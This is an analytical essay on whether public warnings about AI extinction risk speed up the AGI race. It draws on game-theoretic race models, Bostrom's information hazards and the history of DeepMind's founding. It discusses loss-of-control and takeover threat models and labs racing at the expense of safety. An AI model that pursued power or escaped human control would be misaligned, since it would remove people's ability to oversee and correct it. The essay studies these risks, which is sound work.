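# Do public warnings about AI danger accelerate the race they warn against?

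## What does it mean to say that warnings speed up AI?

Since the early 2000s, philosophers, computer scientists and the founders of AI companies have warned in public that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. They are mainly concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A machine that could end humanity would also be the most powerful ever built, so it is hard to warn people about the danger without telling them how powerful the technology could be. In 2024, Axios' column *Behind the Curtain* noted that pessimists and optimists about AI agree that it is "unimaginably gigantically powerful", and that this belief is convenient for the people who make it.

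Some critics conclude that the warnings backfired. They argue that investors, founders and governments absorbed the claims about AI's power but ignored those about its danger, so the warners helped start an AI race, a competition in which developers or states gain by being first and can move faster by spending less on safety. The philosopher Émile P. Torres wrote in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that "no group has done more to accelerate the race to build AGI" than the "doomers" themselves. That may be right, but testing it requires knowing which statements count as warnings, what counts as speeding up, and what would have happened if the warners had kept quiet.

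The warnings are easy to date. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was writing about machine intelligence as an existential risk (one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) by 2002, and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who later created the website LessWrong, published a chapter on AI and global risk in 2008. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The same year Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a shutdown of the largest computing clusters,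 and Altman and other company leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in a thread that soon dominated headlines and cable news, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who works on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. This autumn Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the odds of extinction or a comparable derailment at about one in three, which he described as an intuitive figure (NDTV Profit, *Sounding the Alarm*, 2026).

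### Four kinds of speech

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of speech as the same. One kind is enthusiasm for AGI, the claim that it would be wonderful and should come soon. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", is a clear example. The young Yudkowsky is a less expected one. In 2001 he set up SL4, a mailing list whose description included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the point at which AI begins to redesign itself and improves at a runaway pace.

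A warning is a public statement that AI may cause catastrophic harm, made so that people will act to prevent it. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is an unusually pure example. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it doesn't promise riches or advise on who should build the technology.

Race framing presents AI as a contest that one's own side must win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects recent American examples. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Race framing can start from the same premise as a warning, that AI will be very powerful, and lead to the opposite advice. In *How to make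 the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasts a "competition" frame, in which what matters is who builds transformative AI, with a "caution" frame, in which the worst outcomes come from building it too fast or too recklessly, so the remedy is coordination.

A company's publicity for its own model may also include talk of how dangerous the model is. In early 2024 OpenAI let only selected creators, researchers and safety testers use its new video tool, Sora. The restriction may have been simple caution, but it also gave everyone else the impression that the tool called for caution. Coxon evidently expected readers to take his thread as this kind of publicity, because he wrote in it, "This is not a marketing stunt."

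These categories are for sorting statements and work poorly for sorting people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent and added that otherwise things will go "really, really great". He was expressing both alarm and enthusiasm, and had by then raised $7.3 billion. An investor who gave him money after hearing this might not know whether the warning or the enthusiasm had been persuasive.

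Still, it helps to separate warnings from other actions. Torres says that doomers sped up the race by investing in AI companies, founding them, working at them and organising conferences, as well as by writing. An investment may well speed up AI, but it is not a warning, and someone who thinks the warnings did no harm can consistently think the investment was a mistake. Torres could reply that the warning led to the investment. Yudkowsky's blog posts persuaded Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that AGI was dangerous, and Tallinn later helped to fund Anthropic. If the one led to the other, the warning did contribute, but showing this requires evidence for each step in the chain of causes.

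### Three meanings of acceleration

"Acceleration" can mean that powerful AI arrives sooner, that more competitors build it, or that each competitor takes less care.

Suppose a single company is five years away from AGI. A frightened billionaire gives it money, it hires engineers and safety researchers in the same proportion as before, and it finishes in four years. AGI has come earlier, with no new rival and a company that is no less careful, though the rest of the world has had a year less to prepare. If instead a third of the staff leave over safety worries and found a second company, there are two competitors, and AGI may even come later because they split the talent and the chips. In a third case, everybody stays, but a rumour about a foreign project leads management to move the safety team onto product work. If the date depends on a delivery of chips, the same company still builds AGI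 in year five, but tests it less.

In practice, the three tend to occur together. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a developer in a hurry is always tempted to take less care. The strength of the link depends on details, as a small mathematical model shows. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

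If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, then no team gains by changing its own level of care when all *n* teams choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), provided this is less than 1. In this case, more competitors do mean less care. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, while five teams each choose *s* = 1/5 and the chance is 80 per cent.

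But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability counts for more, adding teams can reduce the danger. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the formula in the paper gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five. A weak team still cuts more corners when it has four rivals than when it has one, but it seldom wins in a field of five. So even in a model this simple, a warning that brought one more laboratory into the race could raise the danger or lower it. The model can't show whether warnings make AI arrive earlier, because Armstrong and colleagues leave calendar time out of it.

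Developers can also become less careful when no new competitor enters the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Playing a game is very different from running a company, so this is weak evidence about any actual laboratory. But it suggests that news about who is ahead could affect safety separately from news about how powerful AI will be.

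### Information hazards

Before OpenAI existed, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave the general problem a name. It defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A blueprint for a hydrogen bomb is an example. So is the bare idea that fission could make a bomb, since a well-prepared developer can work out the details. The type most relevant to AI is what Bostrom called an attention hazard, where "the mere drawing of attention" to an especially powerful idea or piece of data makes harm more likely, even though the material is already public.

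Attention hazards arise because someone who wants to do damage has many options and cannot tell which are best. If defenders spend all their time discussing viruses, they show him where to look. Bostrom therefore rejected the argument that an idea already in the public domain can do no further harm, because fresh discussion makes it more salient. He did not think silence was safe either, since a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea advertises its value.

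AI fits this account fairly well. Bostrom's searcher is an adversary, whereas people who found AI companies mostly expect to do good, or at least to profit, but they still fit the definition because it requires harm and not malice. The definition also covers only true information. If superintelligence is a fantasy, then talk of its dangers cannot be an information hazard, and a critic who thinks so needs a different complaint, such as "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts and amplifies inflated claims about a technology's power.

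Bostrom acknowledged that efforts to think about existential risk, his own field, might do more harm than good, but wrote that "one likes to believe" they reduce risk on balance. He offered no estimate to support that hope. His paper catalogues possible harms of information and expressly leaves aside how common they are and how they compare with the benefits.

Attention to AI could speed up its development by attracting capital, new entrants or state interest. Investors might conclude from a warning that AI will be worth a lot of money. Able people might start or join a laboratory, often aiming to be the careful ones. Officials might decide that the technology is too powerful to leave to a rival country.

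### Reading, founding and what would have happened anyway

The case for influence often takes the form "X read Y and then founded Z". In a half-joking remark in 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky with a part in the decision to start OpenAI. The wiki page *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* quotes an interview in which Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy described the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of concern about AI risk had been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and faster AI progress overall. Berger added that he was not saying Nielsen was necessarily right.

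To show that a warning sped up AI, critics need to compare what happened with what would have happened without the warning. Showing that the warning came first is not enough. People who sought out essays on AGI in 2008 were already interested in AGI, so their ambition may have led them to the essays rather than the reverse. If X had stayed at home, somebody else might have founded something much like Z. Z may also have hired its researchers away from other AI projects, which then moved more slowly.

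Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that X would have founded Z without ever reading Y, and that if he had not, a rival would have built the equivalent two years later. Then Y brought the work forward by an expected 0.3 × 2 years, or about seven months. If the rival would have taken ten years, the figure is three years. X may say sincerely that Y changed his life, but his testimony settles only part of the question. The size of the effect also depends heavily on how long the replacement would have taken, and X is not especially well placed to know that.

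The answer also depends on which warnings one imagines removing. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a piece of speculative fiction posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, removes nearly all of them: Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or Altman, the leading scientists never worry, and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI exists. Large models arrive years later than they did in reality, but once firms notice that bigger models work better, they scale them up very fast, with hardly any safety work. In that story, the warnings had brought AI sooner but made its later development slower and more careful. As the essay acknowledges, none of this is evidence, but it does illustrate how removing the warnings could change more than the pace of AI development.

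Someone deciding whether to speak out today faces a much smaller question, which is how one more warning would affect the race. Coxon's thread followed many other warnings, and by a count that Rendall and colleagues cite, 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries were already under way in 2020. The thread's effect could be tiny even if the writings of the 2000s had a large one. It could also be large even if theirs was tiny, since a government that did not act on two decades of warnings might act on one that drew 24 million views.

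## How could a warning speed up the race it warns against?

Suppose an investor thinks an AGI project has a 1 per cent chance of working. Success would pay him 1,000 and entry costs 20, in arbitrary units. His expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is less than the cost, so he stays out.

Then he reads a warning and comes to believe that the chance of success is 10 per cent, and that one success in five would turn into a disaster costing him 1,000. An average success is now worth 800 − 200 = 600, so entry is worth 0.1 × 600 = 60, three times what it costs. He enters, even though he believes the warning about the danger.

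The two parts of the message had opposite effects on how much he valued entry. If he had learned only about the danger, and still thought the chance of success was 1 per cent, entry would have been worth 6. If an enthusiast had told him only that AGI was feasible, it would have been worth 100. The warning therefore attracted him less than enthusiasm would have, and it attracted him only because it raised his estimate of feasibility. This is the simplest form of attention hazard. Someone who already put the chance at 10 per cent would have learned only about the danger, and would have lowered their valuation of entry from 100 to 60. If entry had cost 80, the same warning would have kept that person out.

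A worse disaster would deter the investor too. If it meant a loss of 3,000, an average success would be worth 800 − 600 = 200, and entry would be worth 0.1 × 200 = 20. That is exactly what he would have to pay, so he would expect only to break even. If the loss were any larger, he would expect to lose money by entering. Extinction is presumably worse than losing three times the prize, so one might expect warnings of extinction to deter everyone who believes them.

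### "Someone will build it anyway"

That reasoning assumes that the disaster won't happen if the investor stays out. Suppose he thinks instead that if AGI is feasible, a rival will certainly build it, with the same one-in-five chance of disaster. If the disaster would cost him 3,000, staying out has an expected value of −0.1 × 0.2 × 3,000 = −60. If he enters and gets there before the rival, he faces the same expected loss but also has an expected prize of 80 and an entry cost of 20, so his expected value is −60 + 80 − 20 = 0. If the disaster would cost him 10,000, staying out is worth −200 and entering −140. Entering is better by 60 in both cases, because he bears the same risk of disaster whether or not he enters.

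The rival can affect his decision even if he isn't certain that it will build AGI. If *q* is the probability that the rival builds a feasible AGI when he does not, he enters whenever his loss from the disaster would be less than 3,000/(1 − *q*). With no rival, the limit is 3,000. At *q* = 0.5 it is 6,000, at *q* = 0.9 it is 30,000, and at *q* = 1 no disaster is large enough to stop him. His decision can therefore depend on whether "someone will build it anyway" means "probably" or "certainly", and people who use the argument seldom say which. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, treated it as certain in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

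The economist David Tan worked out a general version of the argument. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two players who could each deploy AGI. The leader pays *I* to deploy it. With probability *π* the system does what its makers intend and is worth *V*, and otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

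- leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Leading beats following whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, regardless of *D*. But the leader expects to gain overall only if *πV* is greater than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. Tan calls the range between those two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy at an expected loss because they think following would be worse. If the investor already knows that AGI is feasible, his figures are *π* = 0.8, *I* = 20 and *D* = 3,000. He would deploy for any prize above 25, although he needs a prize of 775 to break even. Raising *D* to 10,000 raises the break-even prize to 2,525 but leaves the prize that triggers deployment at 25.

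A more frightening warning can speed people up, not just fail to slow them down, if they think they are more careful than their rivals. Tan shows that such a player has an extra reason to lead, the "saviour premium", equal to the loss from a disaster, *D*, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of success. If the investor thinks his own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and his rival's with probability 0.7, the premium is 300 when *D* is 3,000 and 1,000 when *D* is 10,000. The worse he believes the disaster would be, the more he wants to get there first. Several competitors can each believe they are the safest, though at most one of them can be right. Tan connects the result to the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each take an action alone and whoever most overrates its value is the most likely to take it.

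Tan also argues that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, would fail to stop the race. He notes that competition between the United States and China intensified in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of the danger. That fits his model, but it could also have happened if the warnings had no effect and everyone was responding to better products.

### When the danger does deter

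The danger cancels out of a player's decision only if the rival will go ahead whatever the player does. Tan assumes this, since his players are already racing and each treats the other's acceleration as the default. In other models, restraint can reduce the danger, so the danger affects the decision.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading state and a lagging one, varying the gap between them and the risk of catastrophe. For some combinations, racing is the only stable outcome. But each state also has a risk threshold above which its best response is to pause even if the other keeps racing, because the potential harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence outweighs what it can expect to gain by racing. If warnings convinced both governments that the risk was above their thresholds, the race in this model would end.

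*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more equivocal result. It models two firms that can either race or move no faster than safety allows. A firm that secretly races builds a lead until its rival notices and races too, but exposes itself to the disaster in the meantime. If the hazard is low enough, the firms cannot sustain restraint however quickly they catch each other cheating, and if it is high enough, they can sustain it however slow detection is. But as long as detection takes any time at all, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. So two firms could both believe a warning and prefer that everyone slow down, yet carry on racing because they lack a way to slow down together. The paper suggests that an outside evaluator working inside the laboratories could track their research and so detect cheating sooner.

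It is also unclear whether the race is worth winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a state gains a decisive advantage from AI only if it keeps control of the AI. If losing control is a serious risk, the expected benefit of racing falls, even against an opponent who has stopped. Similarly, Katja Grace, who writes the AI Impacts blog, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people can be racing in earnest even though going fast isn't clearly in their own interest.

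This objection works even when a rival is certain to build AGI. Suppose that four successes in five end in disaster, instead of one in five. Entering is then worth an expected 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 to the investor, which only covers his entry cost, so he has no reason to enter. The size of the disaster still cancels out of his decision, but its probability matters because a disaster also destroys the prize. On this reasoning, the title claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, should discourage a self-interested developer who believes it. A warning that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent leaves most of the prize's expected value intact, so it may do little to discourage him, however terrible the catastrophe.

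### How carefully the racers build

A warning might also make developers who are already racing more or less careful. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams have capabilities between 0 and *µ* and can give up some safety, *s*, for a better chance of winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity.

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can raise its chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ* if it reduces its safety level by a small amount *ε*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than seeing an equally careful rival win, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The team stops reducing safety when the gain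 and loss are equal, which gives the formula already quoted, *s* = *µ*/(*en*), with full safety as the upper limit.

A warning might change any of the quantities in this formula. It might raise *n* by drawing in people like the investor. It probably can't change *µ* much, because *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, which depends mainly on the technology. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where cutting corners gains little, and a warning could help if it persuaded researchers to switch.

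The effect on enmity is less obvious, because *e* is a ratio. It is what a team loses if a rival succeeds instead of it, divided by what it loses if there is a disaster instead. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 40 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 60/100 = 0.6, and with two such teams and *µ* = 1 the chance of disaster is about 17 per cent. If a warning persuades both teams that a disaster would be far worse, at −100, enmity falls to 60/200 = 0.3 and both teams choose full safety. If the warning instead persuades them that winning would be worth 200, while a rival's success stays at 40 and a disaster at 0, enmity rises to 160/200 = 0.8 and the chance of disaster to about 38 per cent.

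If the warning conveys both the power and the danger of AI, enmity is 160/300, or about 0.53, and the chance of disaster is about 6 per cent. With these invented figures, the warning makes an existing race safer, though other figures would reverse the result. The example shows that a message can bring in new competitors and also make the existing ones more careful, so evidence of one effect is not evidence against the other.

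### News about who is ahead

In the same model, disaster is generally more likely when the teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. When both capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*. A team that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when both *µ* and enmity are low.

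Their model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption and found that the danger of public information depends on it. In their model, two states compete, and the weaker one can win by luck. A parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, controls how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead, after subtracting safety, wins about 52 per cent of the time when *m* = 1, about 65 per cent when *m* = 6 and more than 99 per cent when *m* = 50.

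When states learn each other's capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. If the race is highly decisive and enmity is high, the danger from close contests outweighs the benefit from uneven ones, and this public information is riskier than private information, where each state knows only its own capability. When luck matters more, cutting corners gives a smaller advantage and close rivals quickly become more careful, so public information is safer. With the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at *m* = 6. Keeping each state ignorant even of its own capability is always at least as safe as private information.

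They illustrate the danger of a close public race with Sputnik. Before the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, President Eisenhower had treated the speed of the American satellite programme as a low priority. Afterwards he pushed the programme forward, and the United States had a satellite in orbit by January 1958. The case shows that a public demonstration of progress can hurry a rival along. It is weaker support for the model, because each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap was matched with one historical case, and *m* could not be measured in any of the cases.

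Both models also cover only information about capability, not what happens when people learn that a technology is dangerous. Their results hardly apply to an open letter about extinction, which doesn't reveal to a laboratory how far ahead its competitor is. They apply much better to an employee who warns the public by describing what his company's unreleased system can do. A warning might also change how decisive people think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states see a race as decisive when they are confident of rapid progress, and in their model greater decisiveness usually means greater danger. "AGI is close and we know how to build it" would then be a riskier thing to tell a competitor than "nobody understands what these systems will do", although both could appear in the same warning.

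### More firms and more money

The effect of the money a warning attracts depends on whether it goes to an existing company or a new one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

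In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value, much as players do in Tan's suicide region. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). She said a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

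In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. The effect on the risk of doom, given that AGI arrives, depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk, but in a crowded market the extra money increases it. A frightened billionaire who funds one of a few careful laboratories could therefore make AGI arrive sooner and more safely, while the same money could do harm in a crowded field. If he uses it to found another laboratory, he also adds a competitor. Nobody knows where the critical size lies in the real industry.

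Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also offer an explanation for executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it. A firm caught in such a race may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because common limits would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. In their model, a single firm can even slow the others down if it convincingly commits to moving more cautiously. On this view, a chief executive's warning could be an attempt to get out of the race, though it would have to convince rivals.

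### Rivals who suspect a trick

A company that wants its competitors to slow down has a motive to exaggerate the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines what happens when the competitors know this. In the model, two laboratories each have a private system for detecting signs of catastrophic risk. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

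One result is what the paper calls a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Each laboratory acts only when the evidence of risk passes a threshold, and it sets that threshold too high because acting could make it fall behind in the race. Evidence that should be compelling then fails to bring about joint action. This can happen even if every laboratory sees the danger and cares about it, because each may still be afraid to act alone.

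The paper also finds that selective disclosure can backfire. If a laboratory shares only the evidence that makes a threat look severe, it undermines trust in anything it shares. As a rough illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. An honest laboratory always reports the danger if it is real, and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. If the rival is sure the laboratory is honest, a report should raise its estimate to about 53 per cent. But if the rival thinks the laboratory is equally likely to be honest or a manipulator that would report the danger in any case, the same report should raise the estimate only to about 17 per cent.

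According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rivals who receive it are close to verifying the evidence for themselves. The laboratories best able to check a claim about a frontier system are probably those nearly level with its maker. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, those are also the competitors most tempted to cut corners.

This distrust could make a warning more likely to accelerate the race. The investor at the start of this section believed everything he read. If he had accepted the claim about feasibility but dismissed the danger as self-serving, he would have valued entry at 100 instead of 60. A rival laboratory might conclude that the company giving the warning has made impressive progress and wants its competitors to stop. The paper doesn't claim that this happens, and its results apply most directly to warnings between competitors.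 Listeners have less reason to distrust a retired professor who owns no shares in the industry.

Trust also affects whether firms stop racing. In issue 468 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes another model of racing firms, in which every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust between the firms is low. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster, and at high levels, endless racing becomes very unlikely. Making it easier for firms to observe each other doesn't always help. A firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation before it stops, and if both firms wait, neither stops first. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is fast enough. A warning could therefore leave both firms racing if it persuaded each of the danger but also convinced each that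 the other was lying.

### What the models leave out

Of the five main models, only the early-warning model includes warnings, and those are messages between two laboratories. To apply the others, someone has to choose which parameter a public warning would change, and whether the warning speeds up the race depends heavily on that choice. If a warning mainly makes disaster look worse, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model become more careful, while the players in Tan's model carry on as before or, if they think themselves safer than their rivals, speed up. The mathematics can't determine which is closer to how real companies behave.

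The models also leave out much of what warnings are meant to do. People who sign open letters are mostly trying to reach governments and the public, who might change the rules for every developer at once. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no government, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model the governments are the ones racing. Both models fix the number of competitors, so neither can show a warning bringing in a new one. The investor does decide whether to enter, but doesn't choose how much to spend on safety. Real people sometimes resign in disgust, or refuse on moral grounds to take part in something that might kill everyone, however good the odds, but none of the players in these models do.

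Finally, none of the crucial numbers come from observing the effect of a warning. The jump from 1 to 10 per cent that brought the investor in is invented. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* takes its figure of a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from surveys of experts, while acknowledging considerable uncertainty in them. But these surveys don't measure how much a warning changes people's opinions, or whether it changes their view of AI's danger more than their view of its power. Applying the entry example to the founder of a real laboratory would require knowing how feasible he thought AGI was before he read the warning, and whether he was already planning to build it.

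## Did early writing on AI risk help to create DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, when few people took the idea seriously. Google bought the company in 2014. Torres argues in Salon that without the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky co-founded, DeepMind would have started later, if at all.

The argument depends on a chain of events. Yudkowsky's ideas reached Legg, Legg met Hassabis, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at the Summit, and Thiel funded DeepMind. Some steps have a participant's account, but others have only a biographer's version or an inference by someone who wasn't there. Yudkowsky also wasn't yet warning about the dangers of AI when this chain began.

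### How Legg came to believe in AGI

The evidence is weakest for the first step. Wei Dai, who has argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, writes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 introduced Legg to the idea of AGI. Dai takes this from an article he links to, so his account is second-hand.

Legg said he formed his beliefs about AI in about 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He said this in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that algorithms able to exploit this growth would become more valuable, so people would look for them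 and probably find them. It should then become possible, during the 2020s, to train a model on more data than a human experiences in a lifetime. He took this seriously enough to leave software engineering and start a PhD in 2003, according to a 2023 profile in TIME.

Both accounts could be true, since the talk might have introduced Legg to the idea and the book might have persuaded him that it was feasible. His interviewers were also asking about his forecast, which may be why he talked about Kurzweil. Still, Legg's own testimony is better evidence of why he thought AGI was feasible than a second-hand report is.

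In either case, Legg encountered enthusiasm for AGI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. According to Dai, Yudkowsky first wanted to accelerate AGI as much as possible because he thought it would have good values by default. A chronology in the comments, which a reader produced with an AI research tool, cites the institute's later account and dates his change of mind to between 2000 and 2003. The change was probably gradual, since by 2001 he was already writing about how to design a self-improving AI that would remain benevolent. But the talk in 2000 came too early to be a warning. If it set Legg on his path, that is evidence that Yudkowsky influenced DeepMind, and it counts against promoting AGI.

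Legg did encounter the warnings later. Torres notes that he contributed to Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list and commented on his articles on LessWrong. But by then Legg was probably already committed. He came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, independently of a physicist who had used it five years earlier, and began his doctorate the following year. Unlike the imaginary investor in the previous section, he already thought AGI was feasible, because of Kurzweil, so he could have learned little from a warning except that AGI was dangerous.

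Legg brought technical ideas to DeepMind from an academic tradition separate from writing about AI risk. In his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", he tried to define intelligence mathematically as the ability to perform well across a vast range of computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. He drew on the work of his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who had described an ideal agent that combines an extremely good predictor with search and a reward signal. Legg told Patel that today's large models fit this picture quite well, because they are very good predictors that developers can extend into agents.

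In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50 per cent and called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century", a remark Torres quotes against him. He had co-founded DeepMind the year before, so the interview shows that a founder could believe the warnings and carry on, but not that fear of AGI led him to start the company. His statement to Patel that he had been concerned about AGI safety since "well before DeepMind" is better evidence that he was worried earlier. Patel also said that Legg's early blog posts gave accelerating safety as a motive for the company, and Legg didn't dispute this. His concern may therefore have been one reason for founding DeepMind, although his belief that AGI was coming had a different origin.

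### Hassabis already had a plan

Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at the Gatsby Unit, a research institute at University College London. Legg had gone there because he was interested in AI and neuroscience, as he recalled in *Google DeepMind founder and leader in artificial intelligence returns to Hamilton*, an article from his home country, New Zealand. He described the founders as "believers that great things were going to happen". That sounds more like ambition than alarm, though people recalling how they founded a successful company may well emphasise the ambition. There is no evidence that Yudkowsky or his institute had anything to do with the meeting.

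Hassabis's interest in AI went back much further. The journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), describes him telling a Japanese board-game master in 1997 that he would one day build a program to beat the greatest human Go player. The next year Hassabis started a video-game studio, Elixir. Charles Matthews, who had mentored him as a Go player at Cambridge, said Hassabis "had a plan" and believes he started the studio simply to gain management experience. After closing Elixir in 2005, Hassabis took a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought he needed to understand the brain before he could build AGI.

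Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis extensively for his biography *The Infinity Machine*, gave a similar account at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch. He said that Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens, when the technology could do almost nothing. Before university, Hassabis was offered a cheque worth more than a million dollars in today's money to stay in the games industry, but he turned it down because he wanted to study computer science.

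Biographies often make a career look more deliberate than it felt at the time, and Hodson had to rely mostly on anonymous sources because Hassabis refused to speak to him. Even so, the two accounts agree that Hassabis already wanted to build powerful AI before Bostrom or Yudkowsky had published the warnings described earlier. Those warnings therefore can't have given him the idea. They could only have affected whether he found the money and colleagues to pursue it.

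### The Singularity Summit and Peter Thiel

Yudkowsky's circle has a much stronger claim to have helped DeepMind raise money. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, which was held every year from 2006 to 2012. Thiel, a technology billionaire, also funded it. The Singularity Institute used the conference to reach potential supporters.

Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in August 2010. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he needed one minute with Thiel, and calls his lecture "an alibi". The talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", proposed imitating the brain's general methods of processing information, without copying its cells or writing every rule of thought by hand. His first slide had a logo in the corner with the name DeepMind, which he had never used in public before.

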